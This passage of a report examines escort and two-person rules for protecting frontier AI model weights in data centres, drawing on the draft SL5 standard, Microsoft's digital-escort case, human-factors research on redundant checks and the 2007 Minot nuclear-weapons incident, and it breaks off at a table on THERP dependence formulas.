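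An AI data centre has fewer visitors than a large airport, so logging them all should be easier. But its managers could easily repeat the airports' main mistake of escorting the same people for long periods. If a contractor's background check is slow and the work is urgent, managers may have the contractor escorted every day for three months. By then the contractor knows the building and the staff, the escorts are less watchful, and the company still hasn't finished the check. The University of Illinois generally reserves escorted access for people who need it on fewer than 15 days a year, which prevents this problem as long as someone keeps track of the days.

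### Microsoft's digital escorts

An escort can also supervise someone who works remotely. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used remote escorting for nearly a decade on US Defense Department cloud systems. The systems held unclassified but highly sensitive data, including material that directly supports military operations.

The department required people who handled such data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents, but many of Microsoft's engineers were abroad. Indy Crowley, a former Microsoft programme manager, told ProPublica that officials had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud. Microsoft considered this too expensive and hired US escorts instead, which Crowley called "the path of least resistance". He had also argued that the government already bought software without knowing the nationality of everyone who had written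 it. This is a fair point about products, which a customer can test before installing, but a command on a live system takes effect at once.

In a typical session described by ProPublica, an engineer in China opened a ticket for a job, such as updating a firewall or fixing a bug, and a US-based escort with a security clearance picked it up. The two met on a video call, where the engineer briefly explained the job and sent commands, which the escort copied and pasted into the government's system. An escort who worked at one contractor, Insight Global, said about 50 escorts there handled hundreds of these interactions a month. The company had advertised the escort job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a clearance, and specific technical skills were "nice to have".

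Many escorts couldn't judge what they were pasting. The Insight Global escort, who spoke anonymously, said that they trusted the engineers but "really can't tell" whether the work was malicious. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, largely agreed. He said that if an engineer sent a harmful script called "fix_servers.sh", the escorts would have no idea. He saw their main job as preventing engineers from viewing passwords and customer data, and said that an escort provided "a recording and a witness". His account carries particular weight because he was defending the system and thought engineers could do only limited damage.

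Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that escorts received training on protecting data and on the commands they used. It pointed to other safeguards, including automated code reviews and Lockbox, an internal process in which a Microsoft employee in the United States reviews requests. If that employee understood the commands, Lockbox may have provided the check that the escorts couldn't, but Microsoft declined to explain how it worked. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president, said that audit logs and other controls left minimal risk. The Insight Global escort was sure that someone would eventually catch a malicious update, but didn't know whether they would catch it before it did damage.

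Microsoft also said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica later obtained the 125-page security plan the company had submitted in February 2025. In it, Microsoft wrote that a screened operator provided "escorted access" to unscreened personnel, but did not mention that some of these people were foreign engineers or worked in China. Department officials had accepted the plan. A former department chief information officer said he had never heard of digital escorts.

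Within days of the first report, Microsoft announced that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025). In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and demanded an outside audit at no cost to taxpayers, according to the department's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*. He also ordered a separate investigation into whether the arrangement had harmed the department's systems.

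The department kept remote escorting at that point. Hegseth had written in July that engineers from any foreign country should never have access, but the department's September rules, which ProPublica quoted, still allowed people from "non-adversarial countries" to work under escort. Escorts now had to be "technically qualified" in the system concerned, and logs had to identify both people and the commands they ran. In December, ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* reported a law that bars people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud.

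The 30 June 2026 revision of the department's cloud security guide seems to go further. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a consultancy's commentary on the revision, concludes that providers may escort people who have no electronic access, such as cleaners and delivery staff, into a building. Anyone who runs commands, views protected information or provides technical support has to meet the personnel requirements themselves. On this reading, remote engineers who don't meet those requirements can no longer do this work under escort.

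The case is evidence that the escort system was a weak control, but nobody has publicly shown that an engineer used it to attack the government. In a later podcast, ProPublica reported that the Pentagon would not comment on whether its investigation had found anything.

### Presence without verification

According to ProPublica, US federal guidelines for maintenance inside government offices already said that escorts should be both cleared and technically qualified. Under Microsoft's arrangement, escorts were far more reliably cleared than technically qualified.

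An escort who knows the limits of a visit but doesn't understand the work can still notice a visitor walking to the wrong rack, taking out an undeclared phone or opening a file of customer records. But a harmful firmware update looks the same to them as a proper one, with the same laptop, cable and progress bar. The escort has to rely on the visitor's explanation, so nobody except the visitor has checked the work. The log will still show that an authorised escort was present, and a manager who reads it later may assume that the escort checked the work.

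Remote escorting can be worse than having no escort. Microsoft's engineers in China had no direct access to the department's systems, so their commands ran only when an escort entered them. An escort who runs a command without understanding it gives the engineer access they would otherwise lack. If the log records only the escort's user account, the command also appears under the escort's name instead of the engineer's.

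Qualified escorts would help, but they can be hard to find because companies often bring in outside specialists for knowledge their own staff lack. The Insight Global escort said that the jobs were too varied for anyone to learn them all. A company can instead have a qualified engineer review the script before the session and let the escort run only that version. In the server room, it can limit the visit to a few permitted parts and ports, so that the escort only has to notice when the technician departs from the list. It can also remove the drives and revoke the server's key before the technician arrives, which leaves little to steal. But some faults appear only while the server is running the model, and those repairs require an escort who understands what the technician is doing.

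## What do AI security standards and developers require?

Airports, laboratories and government agencies wrote most of the escort rules now in use. A voluntary draft standard from March 2026 contains detailed escort rules for AI developers.

The idea predates the draft. In July 2023 Anthropic called for "two-party control" over every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. It argued that large technology companies already worked this way and that even a young AI company could too. It also suggested that governments could make such practices a condition of their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. In 2024 RAND made two-party control one of the benchmarks for SL3.

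Ordinary security standards offered limited help with the details. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, surveyed the most widely used standards and concluded that they were not designed for AI training. Developers therefore either treat a training cluster as a traditional data centre or improvise their own controls.

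A two-person rule that covered only the finished weights would miss two of the gaps. The first is that the standards don't protect checkpoints well enough. These are portable copies of the unfinished model, which the software saves regularly during training so that the run can restart after a fault. The second gap involves the small management controllers that let administrators operate servers remotely. An attacker who takes over the management system can spread across the whole cluster.

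The think tank recommended starting from NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's large catalogue of security controls, and adding requirements for AI. The SL5 draft takes this approach.

### The SL5 draft standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The standard quotes each NIST control it uses and then adds its own guidance. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, and a budget of up to $1 billion. It is mainly meant to protect a company close to automating its own AI research.

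The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, and doesn't expect them to meet the standard now. The Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the Task Force, acknowledges on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of SL5. It also thinks that, on the present path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

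Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, so a missing control may have been left for a later version.

**Weight Enclaves.** The draft protects "covered models", the models a company itself decides are capable enough to need SL5. They run on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, Weight Enclaves further isolate the weights and every system that needs direct access to them, including the systems for training, running, fine-tuning and studying the internals of a model. Each enclave is within a single building.

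Only code that the company has tested and signed may run in an enclave, and interactive coding environments are banned. Reviewers can therefore read the code before it runs, which should make work much easier to approve than on an open command line.

Hardware also limits how fast data can leave. At one megabit per second, copying out a two-terabyte model (16 trillion bits) would take about 185 days. The draft gives no figure for the limit, because the limit depends on the size of the model and on how long the company thinks a theft could go unnoticed. The method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs to send out.

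Larger transfers have to be made on encrypted physical media, so someone has to carry a drive containing the weights. Two-person rules are meant for situations like this. Thiergart and colleagues ask for "appropriate physical safeguards" during these transfers but don't specify that two people must accompany the drive.

All hardware on the protected network, and every place from which people use it, must be inside a **Red Zone**. Companies would build these areas to a subset of the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold highly classified material. People enter through a small vestibule with two interlocking doors, which makes it hard to follow someone in. Red Zones are larger than Weight Enclaves and can include offices in other cities, such as San Francisco.

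The draft also calls for accelerators that hide the weights even from someone who fully controls the server. Such chips would make a lone administrator much less dangerous. But Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the server's main processor, and that commercial designs don't try to resist physical attacks. Until better chips are available, protecting the weights depends more on two-person and escort controls.

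### Five sensitivity levels

The draft sorts every job in a company into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to the access it involves. People at the top level are called custodians.

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations added at this level | Entry to a Red Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) | Baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring | With a custodian as escort |
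| SenL-2 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits, as at SenL-1 | None beyond SenL-1 | With a custodian as escort |
| SenL-3 | Deeper than SenL-2 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | With a custodian as escort |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the person and their references | Acknowledgement of dual authorisation, notice of travel | With a custodian as escort |
| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | Interviews, intensive monitoring of system use, new checks every 13 months | Special protocols, restrictions after leaving the job | Without an escort, but never alone |

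Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can ever be good enough for SL5 without the government's help. They also haven't settled how to screen people who aren't US citizens, or how much monitoring the laws of California and Illinois would allow.

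This weakness is one of their reasons for dual authorisation. If a company can't be sure it has kept a foreign agent out of its top tier, it should at least make sure such an agent can't act alone.

### Who must approve a weight operation

Dual authorisation is NIST control AC-3(2), and each organisation decides which commands require it. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person would endanger the public.

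Thiergart and colleagues add that at least one of the two people who authorise "weight operations" must be a custodian. They probably expect the other to be SenL-4 staff, since an acknowledgement of dual authorisation first appears in the SenL-4 agreement, but the draft gives no minimum level. A company could therefore pair a custodian with a junior employee and still comply with this control as written.

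The draft also does not define a weight operation. Running a model uses its weights, so a literal reading would require two approvals for every question a researcher asks it. The draft emphasizes operations that involve covered models or the keys that protect them, but leaves each company to list the operations that need approval. A company might list copying, moving, decrypting or changing the weights, but it could also list so few operations that hardly anything needs approval.

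AC-3(2) also requires only that the two people be authorised, not that they be competent. Microsoft's digital escorts were authorised, but many of them couldn't judge the commands they pasted. CM-5(4), a stricter NIST control, requires dual authorisation for changes to a system. According to *Dual Authorization*, myctrl.tools' copy of the control, both people must have the skill to judge whether a proposed change correctly implements what was approved. Version 0.1 doesn't include CM-5(4), which would be a useful addition.

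The draft is firmer on enforcement. The company has to build the rule into its systems, either by splitting cryptographic keys between people or by using software that collects the approvals. A written policy that asks engineers to find a colleague first isn't enough.

### Does an escorted vendor count as the second person?

Under NIST's physical access control PE-2(3), an organisation can choose who may enter a facility without an escort. Thiergart and colleagues allow only custodians to enter unescorted, and add that "two authorized individuals must be present at all times". A custodian must continuously escort everyone else, including vendors and SenL-4 staff, "with all activities logged".

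Suppose a custodian takes a manufacturer's technician into a Red Zone to replace a power supply. Two people are in the room, and the company has approved both of them for the visit. Whether this satisfies the rule depends on what "authorized" means, and the draft doesn't define it. There are at least three possible readings:

| People in the Red Zone | Only custodians count | SenL-4 staff also count | Anyone approved for the visit counts |
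|---|---|---|---|
| One custodian | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| A custodian and a vendor's technician | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| A custodian and a SenL-4 engineer | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Two custodians and a vendor's technician | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The loosest reading, which counts an escorted technician as one of the two authorised people, is probably wrong. NIST's explanation of the control contrasts visitors who lack clearance with escorts who have "appropriate physical access authorizations", so a technician who needs an escort isn't authorised in this sense. That reading would also leave nobody to check the escort.

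The SenL-4 engineer is a harder case. The engineer may understand the equipment better than a second custodian would, and so be more likely to notice something wrong. But the engineer is in the room only because the custodian is escorting them, and may hesitate to challenge the custodian. The strictest reading is the safest until the Task Force clarifies the point, which it could do by replacing "authorized individuals" with "SenL-5 holders".

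"At all times" presumably means whenever someone is inside a Red Zone, because the draft requires motion detectors there and mentions unoccupied rooms.

The weakest part of the SL5 draft's rule is the word "present", because two custodians at opposite ends of a large data hall are both present in the Red Zone even if neither can see what the other is doing. The U.S. Air Force's two-person rule requires each person to be able to see the other's actions and recognise a wrong step. The SL5 draft doesn't include either condition, limit the number of visitors per escort, or require the entrance doors to refuse a custodian who arrives alone.

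The rule may be too strict for offices. The Red Zones include every office from which people use the protected network, and many researchers there never need direct access to the weights. Read literally, the rule means that a SenL-3 researcher at a desk in San Francisco needs a custodian nearby all day. The company would have to either promote most of its researchers to the top level, which would defeat the purpose of keeping that level small, or post custodians in its offices as permanent escorts. Airports that escorted the same people every day had trouble with this kind of arrangement.

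### What the log must contain

"All activities logged" could mean a line in a visitor book or a record of every step of the technician's work. The draft doesn't specify who keeps the log, who reviews it, how long the company must keep it or what each entry must contain. The phrase also describes escorted visitors, so two custodians working together might not need to log their physical work, since the intensive monitoring of custodians concerns their use of computer systems.

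Video of repairs would help, but the draft bans cameras and microphones from Red Zones under a control on "collaborative computing devices". The control is aimed at conference equipment and may not cover fixed security cameras, but the draft doesn't explicitly exempt them. If they are banned, the record of a repair will consist mostly of the escort's notes, which will omit anything the escort missed.

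The Defense Department has a logging rule for remote escorts that an AI company could adapt for its server rooms. The company would log each rack opened, each part removed and each device connected, and each entry would name both the visitor and the escort.

### The June 2026 update

The Task Force has since revised parts of the text without changing the version number. In an unofficial copy of the web edition, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still gives the version as 0.1 but adds "updated June 4, 2026".

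The section on vetting has changed since March, when Thiergart and colleagues presented the sensitivity levels as the main system and government involvement as something companies might need to pursue. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* now describes two paths. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides whom to clear. This gives the strongest assurance but may require new laws. The other is the set of sensitivity levels, which companies can use on their own. The Task Force now describes vetting at the highest tiers as an active area of research.

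The new text also refers to people with "unescorted access to Weight Enclaves", whereas the March rule concerned Red Zones. For now it is safer to assume that the March rule stands, because the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, in the same copy, still requires SenL-5 for unescorted entry to a Red Zone, together with two-person integrity. If the Task Force moved the escort rule to the enclaves, researchers in ordinary offices would no longer need escorts.

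### Commitments and outside checks

In a 2023 post calling for two-party control, Anthropic wrote that it was implementing such controls itself. Customers and journalists can hold the company to this public commitment. But Anthropic didn't specify in the post which systems the controls already covered or name any outsider who had tested them, so readers can't tell from it whether one engineer could still have reached the weights alone at the time.

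Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former holder of that post at Google DeepMind for their help, but caution that the people they list don't necessarily endorse everything in the document. The list is a reason to think that the draft standard reflects real conditions at these companies, but it isn't evidence that any of them has built a Red Zone or committed to following the standard.

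A company that adopted the whole draft would still largely assess its own compliance. Its chief security officer or a site security manager would certify that each Red Zone meets the building rules, whereas the government accredits its own classified rooms. The Task Force lists as an open question whether private self-certification gives any meaningful assurance.

An outside auditor can test dual authorisation by submitting a request with a single approval and seeing whether the system refuses it. The rule requiring two people in the room is harder to audit, because the auditor's presence changes how people behave and the draft doesn't require a record detailed enough to show afterwards whether staff followed the rule.

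### NIST's data centre draft and RAND's guide

The US government's work on AI data centres leaves most of this subject for later. On 27 July 2026, NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) and took comments until 25 September. The draft analyses threats to the computing environment, including those from insiders.

According to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft excludes personnel, buildings and the site perimeter, which NIST plans to address in a related initiative. So the draft does not cover escorts or two-person rules at the rack.

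For software, NIST recommends a "human-in-the-loop" for critical operations, such as putting a model into service. One person would be enough to satisfy this, and that person could be an engineer deploying a tampered model. The recommendation therefore protects more against unsupervised automation than against insiders.

Following the draft is voluntary, but Wiley Rein notes that earlier NIST publications ended up in government contracts and expects that this one could too. The related work on personnel and buildings may therefore matter more to escort rules than the current draft does.

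Since its 2024 report, RAND has also published a more basic guide, *Baseline Security Controls*. Its design-phase list covers badges, biometric checks, guards and cameras at places where a company keeps its own computers. It also recommends multifactor authentication at the doors of critical areas and a tracked chain of custody for discarded hardware until it is destroyed. The list includes neither a two-person rule nor escorts.

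This is understandable because the guide is for many kinds of AI systems, most of which don't need to withstand a foreign intelligence service. But a frontier developer that followed only this list would know who had entered the server room and have nobody watching what they did there. RAND's list is more precise than the SL5 draft about logging. It recommends that companies keep access logs for 90 days and store log data where nobody can alter it.

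### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators, who work for neither the developer nor its suppliers, also need access to frontier models. They test models for dangerous abilities and check the developer's safety claims, often before release. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, studied the risks of giving outside evaluators access to frontier AI models. They work with RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and consulted 39 experts for the study. They had financial or other support from Google. The paper uses three common terms for how much an evaluator can see. With black-box access, the evaluator sends questions to the model and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the values it calculates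 while producing an answer. White-box access includes the model's weights, architecture, training data and development documents.

Hurel and colleagues list seven risks, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that persists. When developers restrict access because of these risks, evaluators lack the information they need for a proper assessment. Hurel and colleagues propose matching safeguards to the type of access and making the developer, the evaluator or both responsible for each safeguard.

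The SL5 draft has no separate rule for evaluators, so an evaluator who isn't a custodian would be treated like any other visitor for all three kinds of access. Because the protected network has no connection to the internet, even a black-box evaluator would have to come to a Red Zone and work under escort to query a covered model. A white-box evaluator would also need the company to test and sign every version of a program before running it in a Weight Enclave, and studying a model's weights often means revising a short program in response to its results many times a day.

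In practice, the evaluator works at the company's terminal inside a Red Zone, without a phone or laptop, and leaves with only the results the company has agreed to release. This protects the weights well because the evaluator never holds a copy.

Escorting can weaken the evaluator's independence, because the escort works for the company whose model is being tested, can see the tests, and may have the power to stop the session. If the company logs every activity, it also gets a copy of the evaluator's questions and could train later models to do well on them. Making the evaluator a custodian would remove the need for an escort but would not make the evaluator independent, because the company would then vet them, closely monitor their use of its systems, and restrict what they did after leaving the role.

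One compromise is for the escort to watch for hidden devices and attempts to copy files, while the detailed record of the tests goes to a third party that both sides trust. The company could ask to see that record if it had specific grounds to suspect theft. The drawback is that the escort couldn't read the evaluator's screen, so preventing theft through the terminal would depend on the signed code and the limits on outgoing data.

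## Why do two people miss what each assumes the other checked?

Two honest, competent people can both sign for a check that neither made, because each believes the other has made it or will make it. "Assumed verification" describes this but is not an established term, and researchers study its causes under several other names.

Each person can assume that the other has already checked or will check later. A technician who knows that a colleague will inspect the work may not look very closely, because the colleague would catch a mistake. The colleague knows that the technician is careful, so may not look very closely either. The safety consultancy Human Reliability describes both assumptions in a blog post, *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*. The post also describes a case in which people kept adding checks to an error-prone step until there were seven.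 Everyone made the checks together, and each person was probably relying on the others. The writer admits that the number of checks may have grown as the story was retold.

A colleague may check a serial number but misread it. They may also look at the number without taking it in, which isn't a check but would look the same as a careful one on camera.

### Less effort on a shared task

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task as part of a team than they would alone. Cymek and colleagues, drawing on a 1993 meta-analysis by Karau and Williams, report in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) that people tend to loaf more when others can't tell who contributed what or are unlikely to evaluate them, when the task seems unimportant, when their partner performs well, and when their own work duplicates someone else's.

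A second check duplicates the first person's work by design. Hiring good technicians improves that work, but it may also weaken the check, because the second person may rely on the first to have done the job well.

In Cymek and Manzey's 2022 study *Sequential human redundancy*, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other, and the second could see how well the first had done. After learning that the first made almost no errors, the second checkers checked less and less often. They therefore missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone. Cymek and colleagues explain this as a loss of motivation, since extra effort by the second person improves the team's result only slightly and is hard to notice in that result.

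This comparison shows that the second check was weaker than a check by someone working alone, but not that two people together did no better than one. In an earlier experiment that did compare whole teams, Cymek (2018, *Redundant Automation Monitoring*) had participants watch an automated system for failures. Those who shared the task and didn't expect feedback on their own performance made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone, and found 25% fewer failures. Even with its members' results combined, the team did no better than one person.

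The team did gain an advantage when its members expected individual feedback, because each then monitored about as carefully as someone working alone. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, a study from the Technical University of Berlin, also found that expecting feedback reduced loafing, but it used the same three conditions, so it may not be independent evidence. These results are one argument for having each person sign for their own part of a job.

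### Checking after a machine

In a data centre, people often check what a program, not a colleague, has already checked. For example, inventory software may match a server to its work order before a technician looks at the label. Cymek and colleagues tested whether people also put in less effort when their partner is a machine.

Researchers recruited 44 students and analysed the results of 42. Each student searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the program could measure how much of each board the student had uncovered and for how long. One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robot arm appeared to have inspected first, with the defects marked in red. The robot's inspection was staged.

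The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the images, but in the last quarter it missed five of the 24 defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, while those working after the robot found 3.3, so the robot group missed about twice as many.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how much of the boards they uncovered or how long they spent on them. Both said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students in the robot group kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered, which they call "looking but not seeing". They cite a similar finding about airline pilots, most of whom scanned the display that shows the autopilot's mode but didn't notice it was wrong for the situation.

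If this explanation is right, a supervisor can't judge a check by how long it took or whether the technician looked in the right place. But the experiment is fairly weak evidence. The published p-value of 0.029 fits only a one-sided test, which counts a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The red marks might also have drawn the students' eyes away from unmarked defects, which would be a display problem rather than a loss of motivation. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people who filled gift bags alongside a robot or another person did as well as they did alone.

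The students also knew they were in an experiment, which probably made them more careful. Linda Onnasch, who co-wrote the circuit-board study, said in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* that she would expect a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback, though this is her opinion. Data-centre technicians work such shifts, but they are also trained and know the possible consequences of a mistake.

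### Superficial checks at a UK nuclear site

*Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) describes a review of safety-critical checks at an unnamed company licensed to run a UK nuclear site. Watson and Sides work for Greenstreet Berman, the consultancy that helped the company with the review. Two-person checks there had become a superficial routine, and some staff believed that someone else would spot any errors. Once operators stopped taking two-person checks seriously, they also thought less of other safety checks, especially independent verification.

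Watson and Sides describe a framework their own firm developed, and the firm benefits if companies think their checks need expert review. They give no figures. In their summary, they say a large proportion of human failures involved checks, but in the main text they say a large proportion of checks routinely failed, which is a different claim. The paper is therefore better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. Besides shared responsibility, they identify four causes that could also affect two people at a server rack.

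The second person may miss an error because the first has told them what to expect. If a technician says "this is server 14, isn't it?", a colleague who glances at the label will tend to see a 14. If the technician asks "which server is this?", the colleague has to read the label. Human Reliability calls a check "primed" if the first person has already given the answer.

A person who checks the work of someone more senior may notice a problem but say nothing out of deference. The senior colleague will then take their silence for agreement.

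Through **habituation**, people pay less attention to a check that almost never finds anything. Suppose one job in 100 involves the wrong server and the first technician catches 95% of these mistakes. The colleague will then encounter an uncaught mistake about once in 2,000 jobs, or once in nearly four years at ten jobs a week. The colleague may reasonably conclude that the check is a formality, even though it exists to catch that rare mistake.

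**Unclear roles.** Staff at the nuclear site understood the names of the checks in widely different ways, and the procedures were ambiguous. Watson and Sides give an example of two pairs of operators, both told to check that hazardous material is safe to move. In one pair, each operator makes all the checks separately. In the other, one operator makes them while the colleague watches. Both pairs can truthfully report a two-person check, but the second pair's check is less reliable.

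These causes reinforce each other. If the instruction is only "verify the server", the junior technician can easily decide that agreeing with a senior colleague's answer is enough, especially after hundreds of jobs without a mistake.

### Six warheads flown by mistake

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot air base in North Dakota to Barksdale air base in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under its wing. The pilots didn't know the warheads were there. The US Air Force was retiring a type of cruise missile and flying the missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. Each bomber carried the missiles on two pylons, one under each wing, with six missiles on each pylon.

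According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the mistake began when the munitions squadron decided to ship a different pylon because some of its parts were closer to their expiry dates. One planning document recorded the swap, but the documents used for daily work still listed the original pylon, whose warheads nobody had removed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* says instead that the swap was recorded in an informal set of slides. In both accounts, the crews worked from a list that didn't show the swap.

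The missiles looked the same from the outside with or without warheads, so the Air Force required four groups to check what was inside them before the flight. The munitions control centre also had to consult a database. The table combines the Board's account with those in the Department of Defense's briefing of October 2007 and the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a hearing. The investigators published little about what individuals believed, so the last column is an inference.

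| Who had to check | What they did | What they could take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Crew opening the storage shelters | Didn't examine all the pylons | The squadron had already removed the warheads from the pylons on the list |
| Crew towing the pylons | Hooked up the trailer during the first inspection and didn't check inside the missiles | The other crew was inspecting the pylons |
| Munitions control centre | Approved the move without consulting the database | The crews had the right pylons |
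| Crew chief at the aircraft | Accepted the pylons without the required check | The storage area had checked them before releasing them |
| B-52 navigator | Spot-checked only the right-hand pylon, which was the correct one | Minot's crews had checked both pylons |
| Aircraft commander | Didn't confirm or log that someone had checked every missile | The navigator had checked them |

The towing crew's mistake had become normal practice. The crew opening the shelters should have spent about 45 minutes on its inspection before towing began, but the Defense Science Board found that crews routinely overlapped the two jobs to save time. The U.S. Air Force's *Sequence of Events* lists shelters being opened at 8:20 and 8:49, and pylons being moved out at 8:44 and 9:12. (It marks the pylon times as p.m., which must be an error because the pylons left the storage area at 9:25 a.m.) If these times refer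 to two shelters, each pylon was moved out 23 or 24 minutes after its shelter was opened, about half the time the inspection should have taken.

Marking practices had deteriorated too. Crews had once marked a pylon without warheads by putting placards on several of its sides and orange cones around it. By 2007, Minot used a single sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon. The Board couldn't find a written rule for the marking.

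Senator Carl Levin told the hearing that a deputy maintenance chief had noticed that the pylon's number didn't match the plan, but hadn't told a supervisor or asked anyone to check the missiles. The Air Force's witness accepted Levin's list of failures as "pretty accurate". The record doesn't give the deputy's reason. The deputy may have kept quiet out of deference, or may have assumed that the plan had changed, which it had.

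The convoy crew at Barksdale found the warheads that evening, about nine hours after the plane landed and more than 36 hours after the first crew opened the shelters. They found them by following the normal procedure, so the check was feasible and worked when someone did it.

At the October briefing, reporters repeatedly asked Major General Richard Newton why the airmen at Minot had skipped their checks. He said that they were trained and knew the checklists, and blamed a lack of attention to detail and poor supervision. He called it an isolated incident involving a limited number of airmen. Lewis (2007), an arms control researcher, objected in a post titled *An "Isolated Incident"* that such incidents may be very rare but are seldom isolated.

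The Defense Science Board's findings support Lewis. It talked to other crews and found significant confusion about the procedures. The checklists included the instruction to "verify which payload is installed", and some people didn't think this required a physical check. Others might have relaxed because they believed the missiles had no warheads. But the checks were meant to test that belief, and the same checklist applied whatever was inside the missiles.

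Assumed verification probably explains part of the incident. The later crews had good reason to think that someone had already checked the missiles, and each skipped check gave the next crew another reason. Nobody had inspected the pylons before the first crew that morning, so habit, time pressure and trust in the list better explain why that crew neglected its inspection. At the hearing, the Air Force's chief investigator accepted an estimate that about 25 people had failed to carry out a duty, so adding another signature to the same chain might have achieved little.

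One later change did reduce the need for someone to notice a mistake. Rules announced in January 2008 required crews to store nuclear and non-nuclear missiles separately, according to the Arms Control Association's *Air Force Issues New Nuclear Weapons Procedures*.

### A server replacement in a Weight Enclave

A similar chain of assumptions could arise in one of the SL5 draft's Weight Enclaves. The following example is hypothetical.

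Suppose a company plans to replace two old storage servers, 17 and 18. A storage team will erase the drives the evening before two custodians remove the servers and send them to a recycler. On Monday a planner notices that server 22's warranty runs out before server 18's and decides to replace 22 instead. The planner updates the planning sheet but not the work order. The storage team works from the planning sheet and erases servers 17 and 22. The custodians work from the work order and remove 17 and 18, so a full copy of the weights is about to leave the building on server 18.

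The first custodian reads the number on the rack, compares it with the work order and pulls out server 18. The second custodian independently reads the same number and agrees. Both have done what they understand by "verify the server", and it is the server named in the work order. A blank drive looks the same as a full one, and neither custodian has checked whether the drives are blank, because the storage team always erases them beforehand.

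A colleague in another city has to approve the removal. The request matches the work order, and two custodians are on site, so the colleague approves it. A guard at the exit counts two servers on the trolley, sees two servers and three names on the form, and lets the custodians through. The guard probably doesn't know that anyone was supposed to erase the drives.

The company has followed the SL5 draft's rule on presence, since two custodians were in the room the whole time. The log accurately records who removed which server and when, but not whether the drives were blank, because nobody checked.

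Encrypting the drives would help, because nobody could read the recycler's copy once the company had destroyed the key. But each person can also assume that someone else has destroyed the key. In this example, the team that destroys the keys might also have been working from the planning sheet.

Anyone in the chain could have prevented the loss by comparing the drives' serial numbers with the storage team's record of what it had erased. A custodian could also have connected each drive to a test machine inside the enclave and looked for remaining data. This test would work even if the storage team had recorded an erasure that never happened. The company would need to specify in the procedure who runs the test, since otherwise the custodians and the storage team may each assume that the other will do it.

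## How many errors does a second check catch?

Suppose technicians make a mistake in 1% of tasks, and a colleague who checks their work misses 5% of those mistakes. In 10,000 tasks, the technicians make 100 mistakes, and the colleague catches 95 and misses 5.

This calculation is right only if the two people's errors are unrelated. Suppose a scratched label makes "server 14" look like "server 11". If a technician misreads it, a colleague who reads the same label is likely to misread it too. A colleague who catches 95% of mistakes on clean labels will therefore miss more than 5% of the technicians' mistakes overall if many of them come from labels like this one. Specialists in human error call this link between their errors dependence. Deference, habit and reliance on a partner also create it.

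### The THERP formulas

The best-known method for quantifying dependence comes from the nuclear industry. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and it became known as THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. It defines five levels of dependence between two tasks and gives a formula at each level for the chance that the second task fails if the first has failed. In the table, the second task is the check, and N is the checker's miss rate when nothing links the two people. The last two columns assume 100 mistakes in 10,000 tasks, as before.

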